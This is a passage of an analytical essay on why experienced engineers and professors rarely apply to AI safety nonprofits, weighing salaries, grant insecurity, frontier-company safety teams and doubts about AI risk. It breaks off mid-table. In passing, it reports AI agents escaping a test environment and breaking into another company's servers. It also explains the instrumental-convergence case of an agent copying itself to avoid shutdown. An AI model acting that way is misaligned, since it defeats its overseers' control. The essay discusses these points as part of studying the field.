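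Academics, by contrast, may earn more at a safety organization. Epoch AI puts the pay of a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate, at around $50,000 a year, or $200,000 over four years. FAR.AI offers research scientists $120,000 to $190,000 a year, or about $620,000 over four years at the midpoint. Even the bottom of Timaeus's salary band would be a 60% raise. Many postdocs are too junior to count as experienced practitioners, but professors are not. If a computer science professor at an American university earns $200,000 a year, including summer pay, the four-year total is $800,000, the same as the FAR.AI engineer's and half of what METR would pay.

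Pay therefore can't explain why such a professor doesn't apply to METR. Someone who cared most about money could have left for a company years ago. A professor who is still at a university has presumably put something else first, perhaps tenure or the freedom to choose problems, and a higher salary at a nonprofit doesn't replace either. Pay does matter to some professors who consult for companies or own part of a startup, because they would lose income by leaving. It also matters once a professor has decided to go, because the choice is then between METR's $1.6 million and Anthropic's $3.7 million.

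### How well the explanation does on the four tests

Most of the pay gap between industry and AI safety organizations comes from company shares, and the gap is much smaller at some safety organizations than at others. It is large at all of them for an engineer with an offer from a frontier company, though there is no gap for a postdoc.

The pay gap probably deters veterans more than newcomers. At the AI Security Institute, the highest-paid researcher earns little more than twice as much as the lowest-paid. Epoch AI estimates that stars at frontier companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, so the gap grows with seniority. Veterans are also more likely than new graduates to have unvested shares, which they would lose by leaving. But a veteran who has sold shares for fifteen years can afford a pay cut that a graduate with student debt can't. For most people in mid-career,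 vesting and family costs seem likely to outweigh those savings, but nobody seems to have measured this.

If pay determined where experienced practitioners apply, Redwood and METR should attract many more of them than FAR.AI or the AI Security Institute, but no published figures show whether they do. The Institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as researchers, despite a salary ceiling of £145,000. Their moves show that some veterans will accept a large pay cut, at least for a job with other attractions such as early access to models and influence over government, but not how many others the salary put off. METR has had trouble filling jobs at much higher salaries. In December 2025, its listing for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered up to $450,000, plus $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

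The most promising test is to look at what happened when pay changed, because it has changed a lot at several employers. FAR.AI offered $80,000 to $175,000 in *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022), and METR advertised $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers in 2024. The Institute's top package was already £145,000 in a 2025 advert, copied on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*. An earlier Anthropic advert for alignment researchers listed $315,000 to $340,000.

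| Employer | Earlier salary | Recent salary |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research engineer | $80,000–175,000 | $100,000–190,000 |
| METR, technical staff | $180,000–420,000 | $285,548–503,116 |
| Redwood Research, all staff then, researchers now | $100,000–170,000 | $350,000–850,000 |
| AI Security Institute, top level | £145,000 | £145,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $315,000–340,000 | $350,000–500,000 |

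METR's lowest salary rose by 59% between 2024 and 2026, while the Institute's top package did not change from 2025 to 2026. Comparing how applications from experienced practitioners changed at the two would therefore be a fair test of whether pay affects how many apply. Both employers must have these numbers, and publishing them would do more to settle the question than further interviews with hiring managers.

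The only evidence so far is METR's continuing shortage of staff, which counts slightly against the idea that higher pay would solve the problem. The shortage might have been worse without the raise. METR was also competing with rising pay at Anthropic, where the top alignment salary went up by 47% between the two adverts, not counting any change in the value of Anthropic's shares.

Pay very likely stops some engineers at frontier companies from applying to nonprofits (about 85% confidence). It is less likely to be the main reason experienced practitioners as a whole stay away (perhaps 30%), because it doesn't explain why professors rarely apply, and many engineers elsewhere in industry would earn more at METR than they do now.

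### Low pay as a test of commitment

Some people in the field would not want to close the gap even if they had the money. An engineer who turns down $3.7 million for $800,000 shows that they care about the work more reliably than any interview could. This matters more in AI safety than in most jobs, because an employer can't easily check whether a researcher is working on the most important problem or just the most publishable. Someone who joined for the salary may also leave for a higher one. On this view, raising pay would attract more applicants but make it harder to tell which of them to trust.

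The same salary is a much greater sacrifice for some people than for others. Suppose FAR.AI's midpoint salary of $200,000 leaves $140,000 after tax. A 27-year-old who spends $60,000 a year can save $80,000. A 42-year-old with two children and a mortgage in the Bay Area might spend $170,000 and fall $30,000 short every year. The two may care equally about AI risk, but only the first can take the job without drawing on savings or a partner's income. Low pay therefore favors people who have no dependants or are already rich, as well as those who are committed. Experienced practitioners are more likely to have families, so low pay would turn away many of the people employers say they need.

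Nonprofits can pay more than $200,000 and still learn something about an applicant's motives. At the midpoint of METR's salary range, the engineer in the four-year comparison still gives up $2.1 million by turning down Anthropic, which is ample evidence of commitment. That salary would also let the parent in the Bay Area pay the mortgage.

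## Concentrated funding and insecure jobs at safety nonprofits

A nonprofit can pay well and still be a risky place to work, because its donors may stop giving. One argument is that experienced practitioners usually have permanent jobs, and many don't apply to nonprofits because a job there lasts only as long as the grants do. If this is right, longer and more reliable grants would attract more experienced practitioners, even at the same salary.

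Insecurity is a different problem from low pay. A nonprofit that offers $400,000 from a one-year grant pays twice as much as one that offers $200,000 and has five years of money in the bank, but the job is less secure. When nonprofits depend on the same donor, they may also lose their funding at the same time. Suppose two nonprofits each have a 20% chance of losing their funding next year. If their donors are unconnected, the chance that both lose it is 4%. If they share one donor, who will either keep funding both or stop funding both, the chance is 20%, and an engineer who loses a job at one can't count on moving to the other.

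### Grants and renewals

A nonprofit's runway is the number of months it can operate without new income. A nonprofit with $3 million in the bank and costs of $250,000 a month has a 12-month runway, but it has to start looking for money long before it runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, closed applications for its main 2026 round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30. A nonprofit with five months of runway at the deadline would have run out of money before the recommendations were published. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, ran out of funding while waiting for a funding decision, according to a comment on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, though burnout also contributed to its closure.

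The largest nonprofits now get much longer grants. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the field's biggest funder and distributes money mostly for Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Ten researchers at the midpoint of Redwood's salary range would cost $6 million a year, so $70 million could pay them for over eleven years. Redwood intends to grow rather than stretch the money that far, but its researchers have little reason to worry about next year's salary.

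New projects have less security. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a charitable grants platform, lists BlueDot seed grants that last six to 12 months. Nobody seems to publish the share of grants that funders renew, which is the number an engineer would most want to know.

When the main funder refuses a renewal, other donors may take the refusal as a bad sign. As an invented example, suppose half of all applicants are good, and the main funder supports 80% of the good ones and 30% of the rest. A second donor who knows only that the main funder refused should lower their estimate of the chance that the applicant is good from 50% to 22%. This inference is sound only if the refusal was about quality. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, passes over some outstanding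 opportunities because they are outside its scope. A refusal for that reason should leave the estimate at 50%, but funders often give no reason, so the second donor can't tell whether the refusal was about quality or scope.

Donors don't always know when another funder has rejected a project. In *Select examples of adverse selection*, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, describes donors who backed projects because they were confident the fund would too, when it had already rejected several of those projects. Experiences like this give donors a reason to check with each other before giving, which makes one funder's rejection more likely to deter others.

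### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's estimates allow a rough calculation of each funder's share.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
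| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| All others listed | $32 million | 6% | $238 million | 13% |

Some money is counted twice because a few funders give to each other. Coefficient's 2025 figure also includes $85 million from a fund that covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own count is $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field that year, which would make its share 69%. Either way, it supplied about seven of every ten philanthropic dollars in 2025 and will probably supply more than half in 2026.

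Transformer reported a much lower figure in late 2025, saying that Coefficient had given more than $205 million to this work since January 2024. But by Manifund's count, Coefficient's public grants database lists $324.3 million for 2025 alone in the fund devoted to advanced AI, and Coefficient's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. The lower figure may have matched the database at the time, because grants often appear there late. A $160 million grant announced in July 2026 was still missing in November.

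Some funds share a donor, so counting funds overstates the number of separate donors. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. A nonprofit with grants from both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may therefore be relying on Moskovitz for both.

Coefficient reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. This can work like a matching offer, since each new dollar from elsewhere lets a nonprofit accept about one more from Good Ventures, but losing outside money can also force it to give up Good Ventures money. For example, if a nonprofit with a limit of half received $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others, and the others withdrew $1 million, it would have to give up $1 million from Good Ventures too. The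 withdrawal of a quarter of its funding would therefore halve its budget.

FAR.AI has a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and presents diverse funding as a way to offer researchers "competitive, long-term positions". One of the five, the AI Safety Fund run by an industry body, now appears to be winding down. That loss is less serious for FAR.AI than it would be for an organization with a single funder, which could have to close.

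### New money and closures in 2026

Funding grew quickly in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including for higher salaries. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient's staff, describes the shortage of grantmakers as the constraint. A strong research nonprofit is therefore now more likely to be held up by a lack of grantmakers' time than by a lack of money.

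Other new sources of funding are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million of grants in June, but by November had not published a list of recipients. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, to which several companies and charities contribute. Two American science agencies are also offering universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

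The largest potential source of new funding is the staff of AI companies. *Closing the LTFF* mentions billions of dollars in prospective giving from them, but Coefficient says it doesn't know how much will arrive or when. These donations would reduce dependence on Moskovitz, but their value would rise and fall with AI shares. A crash could cut donations just as technology companies stopped hiring, so researchers who lost nonprofit jobs might struggle to return to industry.

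Most recorded closures in 2025 and 2026 affected small organizations and grant programs, such as Arkose, which failed to raise $200,000. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. A successor has opened, and BlueDot now offers grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot's first 95 grants averaged about $59,000, which is less than three months of a $300,000 salary. There seems to be no public count of layoffs at AI safety organizations, so we can't say how often researchers there lose their jobs for lack of money.

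### The FTX Future Fund

The clearest case of sudden funding loss came in 2022. The charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund that February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. The fund's entire team resigned on November 10. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

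Some researchers never received money they had been promised, and others feared that a court would demand back what they had received. Reuters found grantees trying to repay the money before anyone ordered them to, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. A nonprofit in that position can't safely spend even the cash it has, so its real runway may be much shorter than one calculated from its bank balance.

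Safety nonprofits lost less from FTX's collapse than headlines suggested. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, and the Future Fund had earmarked only $30 million for AI safety. One recipient, the Alignment Research Center, got $1.25 million. METR, which began as a project there, is still hiring four years after the collapse.

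Coefficient is unlikely to fail the way FTX's nine-month-old fund did, because its money comes from a long-established fortune rather than a fraudulent exchange. Its donors are more likely to change their minds about what to support. That would give grantees more warning but could affect far more of them, since FTX's $30 million is about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

### What a one-year grant costs an engineer

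Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year in a permanent job and a small nonprofit offers the same salary. The nonprofit has a one-year grant with a 70% chance of renewal each year. If the funder doesn't renew it, the engineer spends six months without income, then returns to industry at the old salary and stays there.

Over four years, the engineer faces three renewal decisions. If each has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 34%, so the chance of losing the job is 66%. Six months without pay costs $150,000, which makes the expected loss about $99,000. The engineer's expected income is therefore $1.10 million, compared with $1.2 million in a permanent job with no risk of layoff.

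| Arrangement over four years | Chance of losing the job | Expected income |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job, no layoffs | 0% | $1.20 million |
| Permanent job, 5% yearly chance of layoff | 14% | $1.18 million |
| One-year grants, 90% chance of renewal | 27% | $1.16 million |
| Two-year grants, 70% chance of renewal | 30% | $1.16 million |
| One-year grants, 70% chance of renewal | 66% | $1.10 million |
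| The same, but returning to industry at $240,000 | 66% | $1.03 million |

Job insecurity reduces expected income by surprisingly little. In the fifth case, a salary about 13% higher would make up for the loss, and the midpoint of METR's range is over 30% higher. Doubling the length of the grant removes more than half of the loss, even if the chance of renewal stays the same.

Whatever their expected income, people need savings to cover the six months without pay. The parent in the Bay Area who spends $170,000 a year would need $85,000, while the 27-year-old who spends $60,000 would need $30,000. An engineer on a work visa might have to leave the country. The loss is also larger for anyone who can't get their old job back, as the last row shows, and time away from a fast-moving company might make it harder to return.

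These figures best describe independent researchers and very small nonprofits. A larger employer combines several grants, so it can keep paying its staff when one ends.

### Whether industry jobs are safer

Technology companies also dismiss people without much warning, so an engineer who leaves one for a nonprofit is not giving up a job for life. In the week that the Future Fund collapsed, Meta announced that it would lay off about 11,000 employees, or 13% of its staff. Google cut about 12,000 jobs two months later.

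An industry job still has two advantages. Meta gave the American employees it laid off at least 16 weeks of base pay, which an organization that has run out of money may be unable to do. Industry also has many more employers, and most of them don't depend on the same investor. The second advantage matters more to an engineer with in-demand skills, but the engineer keeps it after joining a nonprofit. Someone who could get a job at Google before two years at Redwood can probably get one afterwards.

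Professors have more to lose, because they would be giving up tenure for a job that depends on grants. A university that allows a year or two of leave removes much of the risk. Professors can also keep their posts and apply for grants for safety research, so that a rejected application threatens their students' funding rather than their own job. Arkose made a point of telling academics that such work can get funded, and often discussed open grants with professors.

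### Who says that insecurity matters

Most people who cite job insecurity are not themselves practitioners who stayed away. The founder who had too many good applicants in 2023 said that people at technology companies would join an organization but not risk working alone on a grant. FAR.AI, an employer, links stable funding to recruitment, but does so in announcing its own success. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* discusses risk as a deterrent to founding an organization but doesn't name job insecurity as a reason for the shortage of senior researchers. The three engineers who answered Jones's appeal in 2021 complained about location, working hours and rejection. Insecurity may still deter practitioners, since people may not mention a risk they take for granted, but this evidence only weakly supports it as a leading explanation.

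Job insecurity better explains why newcomers apply more readily than experienced practitioners. A graduate has no permanent job to give up and may see a one-year grant as a good start, while a veteran with a family gives up a steady income. Insecurity could also explain why some employers attract experienced staff more easily than others. The AI Security Institute doesn't depend on a donor, and it attracts former frontier-company staff despite low salaries, though its other attractions could explain this just as well.

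The collapse of the Future Fund is a poor test of whether applications fall when insecurity rises, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy and interest in all kinds of AI soared. The long grants of 2026 offer a better test. If insecurity matters much, the number of experienced applicants should grow more at Redwood and Epoch AI than at nonprofits whose funding didn't change. The two grantees' higher salaries and larger computing budgets would make the effect of job security harder to isolate, though.

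Insecure funding probably keeps some experienced practitioners out of independent research and very small nonprofits (about 80% confidence). It is unlikely to be the main reason they rarely apply to safety organizations overall (perhaps a 10% chance), because the best-funded nonprofits can now offer about as much job security as industry and still report that they can't find enough senior staff.

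A funder could test this by promising staff at some of its grantees six months' severance if it chose not to renew their grants. In the example with one-year grants, the promise would cost about $99,000 per engineer over four years. It would reduce the risk of the job without changing the salary.

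## Safety teams at frontier companies as the main destination

Someone who wants to work on AI safety can do so at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and may see no reason to apply anywhere else. If most experienced practitioners who care about safety choose these companies, nonprofits lack experienced staff because the companies outcompete them for candidates. Convincing more engineers that AI is dangerous would then mostly help the companies hire.

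Large safety teams at frontier companies would explain the shortage of applicants to nonprofits only if many of the teams' members would have applied to a nonprofit had the company job not existed. An engineer who joins one of these teams but would otherwise have stayed in online advertising adds to the field without reducing the number of people who apply to METR.

### How many people the companies employ

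Four frontier companies employed 15% of the estimated 600 or so technical safety workers in 2025, so on these figures frontier companies are not the main destination. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta five. The biggest employer was the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, and METR had 31.

A newer count is much higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people at the leading companies focus on safety and thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the total at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies.

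| Company | Technical safety staff, 2025 estimate | Full-time safety staff, March 2026 count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | About 170 (the remainder) |
| xAI | Not listed | Two or three |
| All four | 85 | About 373 |

OpenAI's safety staff can hardly have grown thirteenfold in six months, so the two counts must measure different things. The 2025 estimate was an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It could easily miss an engineer who builds safeguards into a product and publishes nothing. The newer count is probably too high. Mentat points out that the count has no definition of a safety role, so it may include policy staff and people who deal with abusive users.

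Replacing the 2025 figures for these companies with the newer total would raise the frontier companies' share of the field from 15% to about 43%. The 43% figure is probably too high, because it combines a broad count for companies with a narrow one for everyone else. Neither count measures experience, which matters more here than headcount. If most company safety staff are experienced and most nonprofit staff are recent graduates, companies could employ a minority of the field but most of its experienced people.

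MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organization, but these totals don't show how many joined a company. Most of the fellows were also near the start of their careers.

### Engineers who change teams instead of applying

MATS Research found that companies use existing staff to fill most implementation jobs, which involve building safety ideas into products. Outsiders can't prepare for this work because it can only be studied inside the companies. Former fellows have a better chance at the companies' research jobs, especially if they have a particular skill such as evaluating language models.

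Suppose a company needs 20 engineers to build filters against misuse. It moves 15 from other teams and hires five from outside. Anyone who judged veterans' interest in safety by counting outside hires would miss three-quarters of the people who took these jobs.

However, the 15 are weak evidence that nonprofits are losing applicants. Some may have moved because a manager asked them to. An engineer who transfers also gives up little, since they keep their salary, unvested shares and colleagues, and can probably return to their old team if they dislike the new one. Moving to a nonprofit means giving up most of that, so an engineer who is mildly curious about safety might accept a transfer but would be unlikely to apply to METR. Internal hiring explains why many veterans do safety work without having applied for it, but most of them were probably never going to apply to a nonprofit.

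### What a company offers besides money

A company can give its researchers models that nobody outside can use. For example, an insider who wants to know which stage of training makes a model more likely to deceive its users may be able to compare copies saved before and after each stage. An outsider who can only send questions to the finished product can detect the deception but will struggle to trace it to a stage of training.

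Frontier companies also have more computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, and universities are not set up to support work on that scale. Most safety experiments need far less, but some problems may appear only in the largest models. David Krueger told Transformer that, for some researchers, work without model access feels less relevant. Researchers who feel this way might not join a nonprofit even if their planned experiments would run well on a smaller public model.

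Insiders can also influence what the company does. A company researcher who discovers a flaw can tell the team that trains the model directly, while a nonprofit can publish the flaw and hope that someone fixes it. Senior staff sometimes seek broader changes. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic.

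Some outside organizations have part of this access. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. The AI Security Institute also gets early access to models. But an outside investigator needs the company's permission for each project, and a researcher who wants to spend three years on one question may not want to rely on that.

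### Publication review and commercial pressure

Many well-known researchers have moved the other way, from frontier companies to independent safety organizations. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and Benton later left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026.

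These cases are weak evidence of whether more people are joining the companies or leaving them, because researchers who resign over safety often publish their reasons and those who join rarely do. The departures are better evidence of what makes company jobs unattractive.

One complaint is that companies restrict what researchers can publish. Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that studied how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. Brundage left in October 2024, after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI had increasingly limited what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage also expected warnings about AI to be more convincing from a nonprofit, because people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. Two months earlier, another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had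 told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what was fit to publish.

An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that, as part of the company's review, policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than scientific quality, the former employee said, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

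All of these witnesses had left OpenAI, so they may be unusually critical, and their accounts don't show how strictly Anthropic reviews papers. Companies also have legitimate reasons to check papers, since a paper can reveal trade secrets or help criminals. Even so, review is probably a serious drawback for academics and other researchers who publish, because their reputation depends on their papers. It matters much less to engineers whose code would stay inside the company anyway.

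Commercial pressure affects both groups. Hilton told Transformer that OpenAI still had room for research with no obvious commercial use, but suspected that staying insulated from the business would be harder now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in its share prospectus, Anthropic describes AI that helps build better AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to rivals without it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

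A prospectus is a poor guide to what a company will do, because it is a sales document full of legal boilerplate. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The delay is modest, but it gives Anthropic's safety staff reason to hope they can influence big decisions.

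A researcher who loses faith in one company may also move to another, so trouble at a single company doesn't necessarily help nonprofits recruit. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't specify what they had done.

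Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

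Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the disclosure is embarrassing. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether firing them was reasonable.

The effect on recruitment depends more on what other researchers believe. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement. An engineer who believes the company may see only an ordinary disciplinary case, while one who believes the researchers will conclude that a safety job at OpenAI is risky when the work matters most.

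The case also affects people outside OpenAI. METR can investigate a company's systems properly only if employees answer its questions. If employees become afraid to answer, a job at METR loses some of its appeal too.

### The argument against working at a frontier company

Some people in AI safety think researchers should refuse these jobs on moral grounds. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) argues that safety work at these companies helps them build and sell more powerful AI. Methods for controlling a model usually also make it more useful. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. It came partly out of alignment research, and it made chatbots much easier to sell.

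Ellen also objects to "safety-washing", in which a company uses its safety team to attract idealistic engineers, win over politicians and reassure customers. A researcher might contribute to this even if their findings were useless for building products. Managers under competitive pressure can also move safety staff to other work, leaving them to comply or lose their jobs.

80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that safety jobs at these companies aren't harmful overall, and that even a non-safety job there can be the best step for some people. But in its guidance, it also urges great care before joining an organization that might do enormous harm. Other defenders point out that companies need people who can apply safety research. If a nonprofit discovered a reliable way to stop models from lying, someone at OpenAI would still have to build it into training without ruining the model.

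The disagreement depends partly on how much safety work speeds up AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's work at a company raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points, but also brings powerful AI closer, and each day of lost preparation lowers that chance by 0.005 points. The work then does more good than harm only if it brings powerful AI closer by less than two days.

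Defenders add that somebody else would take the job anyway. In the three-day case, suppose that a less concerned replacement would speed up development just as much but do only half as much for safety. The job would be harmful whoever did it, but the outcome would still be 0.005 points better if the first researcher took it. This reasoning works for one person's decision but fails if enough people refuse together. Ellen wants the whole community to stop endorsing these jobs, partly because a collective refusal would warn the public in a way that one person's can't.

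The objection probably leads a few committed people to join nonprofits instead of companies. It matters little to engineers who have never worried about AI causing a catastrophe, and they presumably outnumber those who have. But it affects how to measure the shortage, because if Ellen is right, AI safety loses more when an engineer chooses Anthropic over METR than when one stays in advertising.

### Government institutes

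The AI Security Institute has hired former staff of all three of the best-known companies despite paying much less, which suggests that pay and computing power are not the main reasons veterans choose companies. The Institute may attract them because its early access to models and its influence over government resemble what a company offers. If so, veterans want access and influence, which they can also get outside companies. Nonprofits could then compete by negotiating better access to models, which may be cheaper than matching the value of Anthropic's shares.

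Location could explain part of the Institute's success, however. An engineer who wants to stay in London has fewer options at companies that do most of their work in California. The Institute also doesn't publish how many of its recruits had an offer from a frontier company, or how many years they had worked in machine learning. If most of the people it hired from companies were junior, its success would be much weaker evidence about experienced practitioners.

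The American equivalent, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has attracted at least one very senior researcher. Paul Christiano became its head of safety after working at OpenAI and later founding the Alignment Research Center, Transformer reports. But the 2025 estimate put the US Center's staff at only 10, compared with 75 at the British institute, including policy staff. Being part of a government is evidently not enough to build a large team, and budgets and political support may matter more than the appeal of the work.

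### The applicants whom companies reject

Most people who apply to a frontier company don't get a job there, and they can also apply to nonprofits. Suppose 500 experienced practitioners apply to company safety teams each year and 25 succeed. If one in five of the other 475 applied to nonprofits, that would be 95 applicants, almost as many as the 100 in the earlier example, in which 1% of experienced job-changers applied to safety organizations.

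So if veterans are applying to company safety teams in large numbers, most of those rejected must be giving up on safety work. In that case, they wanted a job at a frontier company more than a job in safety. The companies could test this by offering to pass rejected finalists' details to nonprofits. The share who accepted an interview with a nonprofit would be better evidence of interest in safety than anything available now.

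Losing the 25 people whom companies hire could still be serious for nonprofits. If about a third of the 100 applicants could do the job and would take it, as the earlier example assumed, adding 25 more such people would increase the number of applicants by 25% but the number of suitable ones by about 75%. Competition from companies could therefore explain why good candidates are scarce even if it barely changes how many people apply. Some of the 25 may also have applied to a nonprofit and turned down its offer, in which case part of the problem is that candidates decline offers, not that they fail to apply. Nonprofits could check this by asking everyone who declines an offer where they went instead.

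Companies probably draw veterans away from other AI safety organizations more than they do newcomers. Only people already inside a company can transfer to its safety team, and the implementation jobs require years of software experience. Graduates rejected by a company can also apply to dozens of fellowships, whereas rejected veterans already have a job they can stay in.

OpenAI's dismissals could show whether applications change when company jobs become less attractive. If veterans choose mainly between companies and nonprofits, METR and Redwood should have received more applications from them since October, especially from OpenAI staff. But nonprofits would have gained little if most of those who lost interest in OpenAI applied to Anthropic instead, as Lazzaro's 2024 report suggests they might. Only two months have passed, and nobody seems to have published the application numbers.

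Frontier companies very likely hire some of the candidates nonprofits most want (about 90% confidence). They are much less likely to be the main reason few experienced practitioners apply to nonprofits (perhaps 20%). If they were, the people they reject should still be applying to nonprofits, but hiring managers' complaints suggest that few suitable ones do.

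## Doubts about the risk from advanced AI

An engineer who thinks advanced AI poses no serious danger has little reason to take a job in AI safety, whatever the salary. If most experienced practitioners think this, it would explain why they rarely apply to either nonprofits or company safety teams. Better pay and longer grants would then attract few of them until the field had persuaded them that the danger is serious.

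Skepticism about AI risk covers at least five different beliefs, and someone can hold several of them and still want a job in AI safety.

### Five reasons not to worry

Many practitioners think AGI is so far off that work on its dangers can wait. That is a sensible reason to avoid research on systems that don't exist yet, but a poor one for turning down the AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies are about to release.

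Others expect AI to remain a tool with no goals of its own, so research on preventing it from rebelling looks pointless to them. They could still apply to a team that works on misuse, such as criminals using AI to write malware.

A related belief is that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Safety researchers reply with the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. For example, an AI agent whose only goal is to earn money for a fund can't earn any after someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to copy itself to another server first. Skeptics can answer that current models have no such lasting goals, or that engineers can train a model to accept shutdown. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are a problem for this view, because they reached servers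 that OpenAI didn't control. Even so, someone who trusts the off switch might want to build the monitoring systems that tell people when to use it.

Some engineers accept that AI could fail dangerously but expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem. They argue that companies can't sell a model that ignores instructions, and so have a strong incentive to fix such faults without help from a nonprofit. One reply is that customers complain only about faults they notice, so a model that deceives them well will cause few complaints. An engineer who rejects this reply could still join a safety team at Anthropic, where that engineering happens, but would see less point in working at a nonprofit like METR.

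Finally, some people think other harms, such as misinformation, job losses or biased loan decisions, matter more. This belief is probably the most reliable deterrent to alignment research, because people who hold it have other work they consider more useful. Whether it also deters them from other safety jobs depends on the harm, since many safety employers work on cyberattacks but few work on bias.

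### How common the doubts are

The most detailed evidence on these beliefs comes from a small survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

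| Statement | Agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
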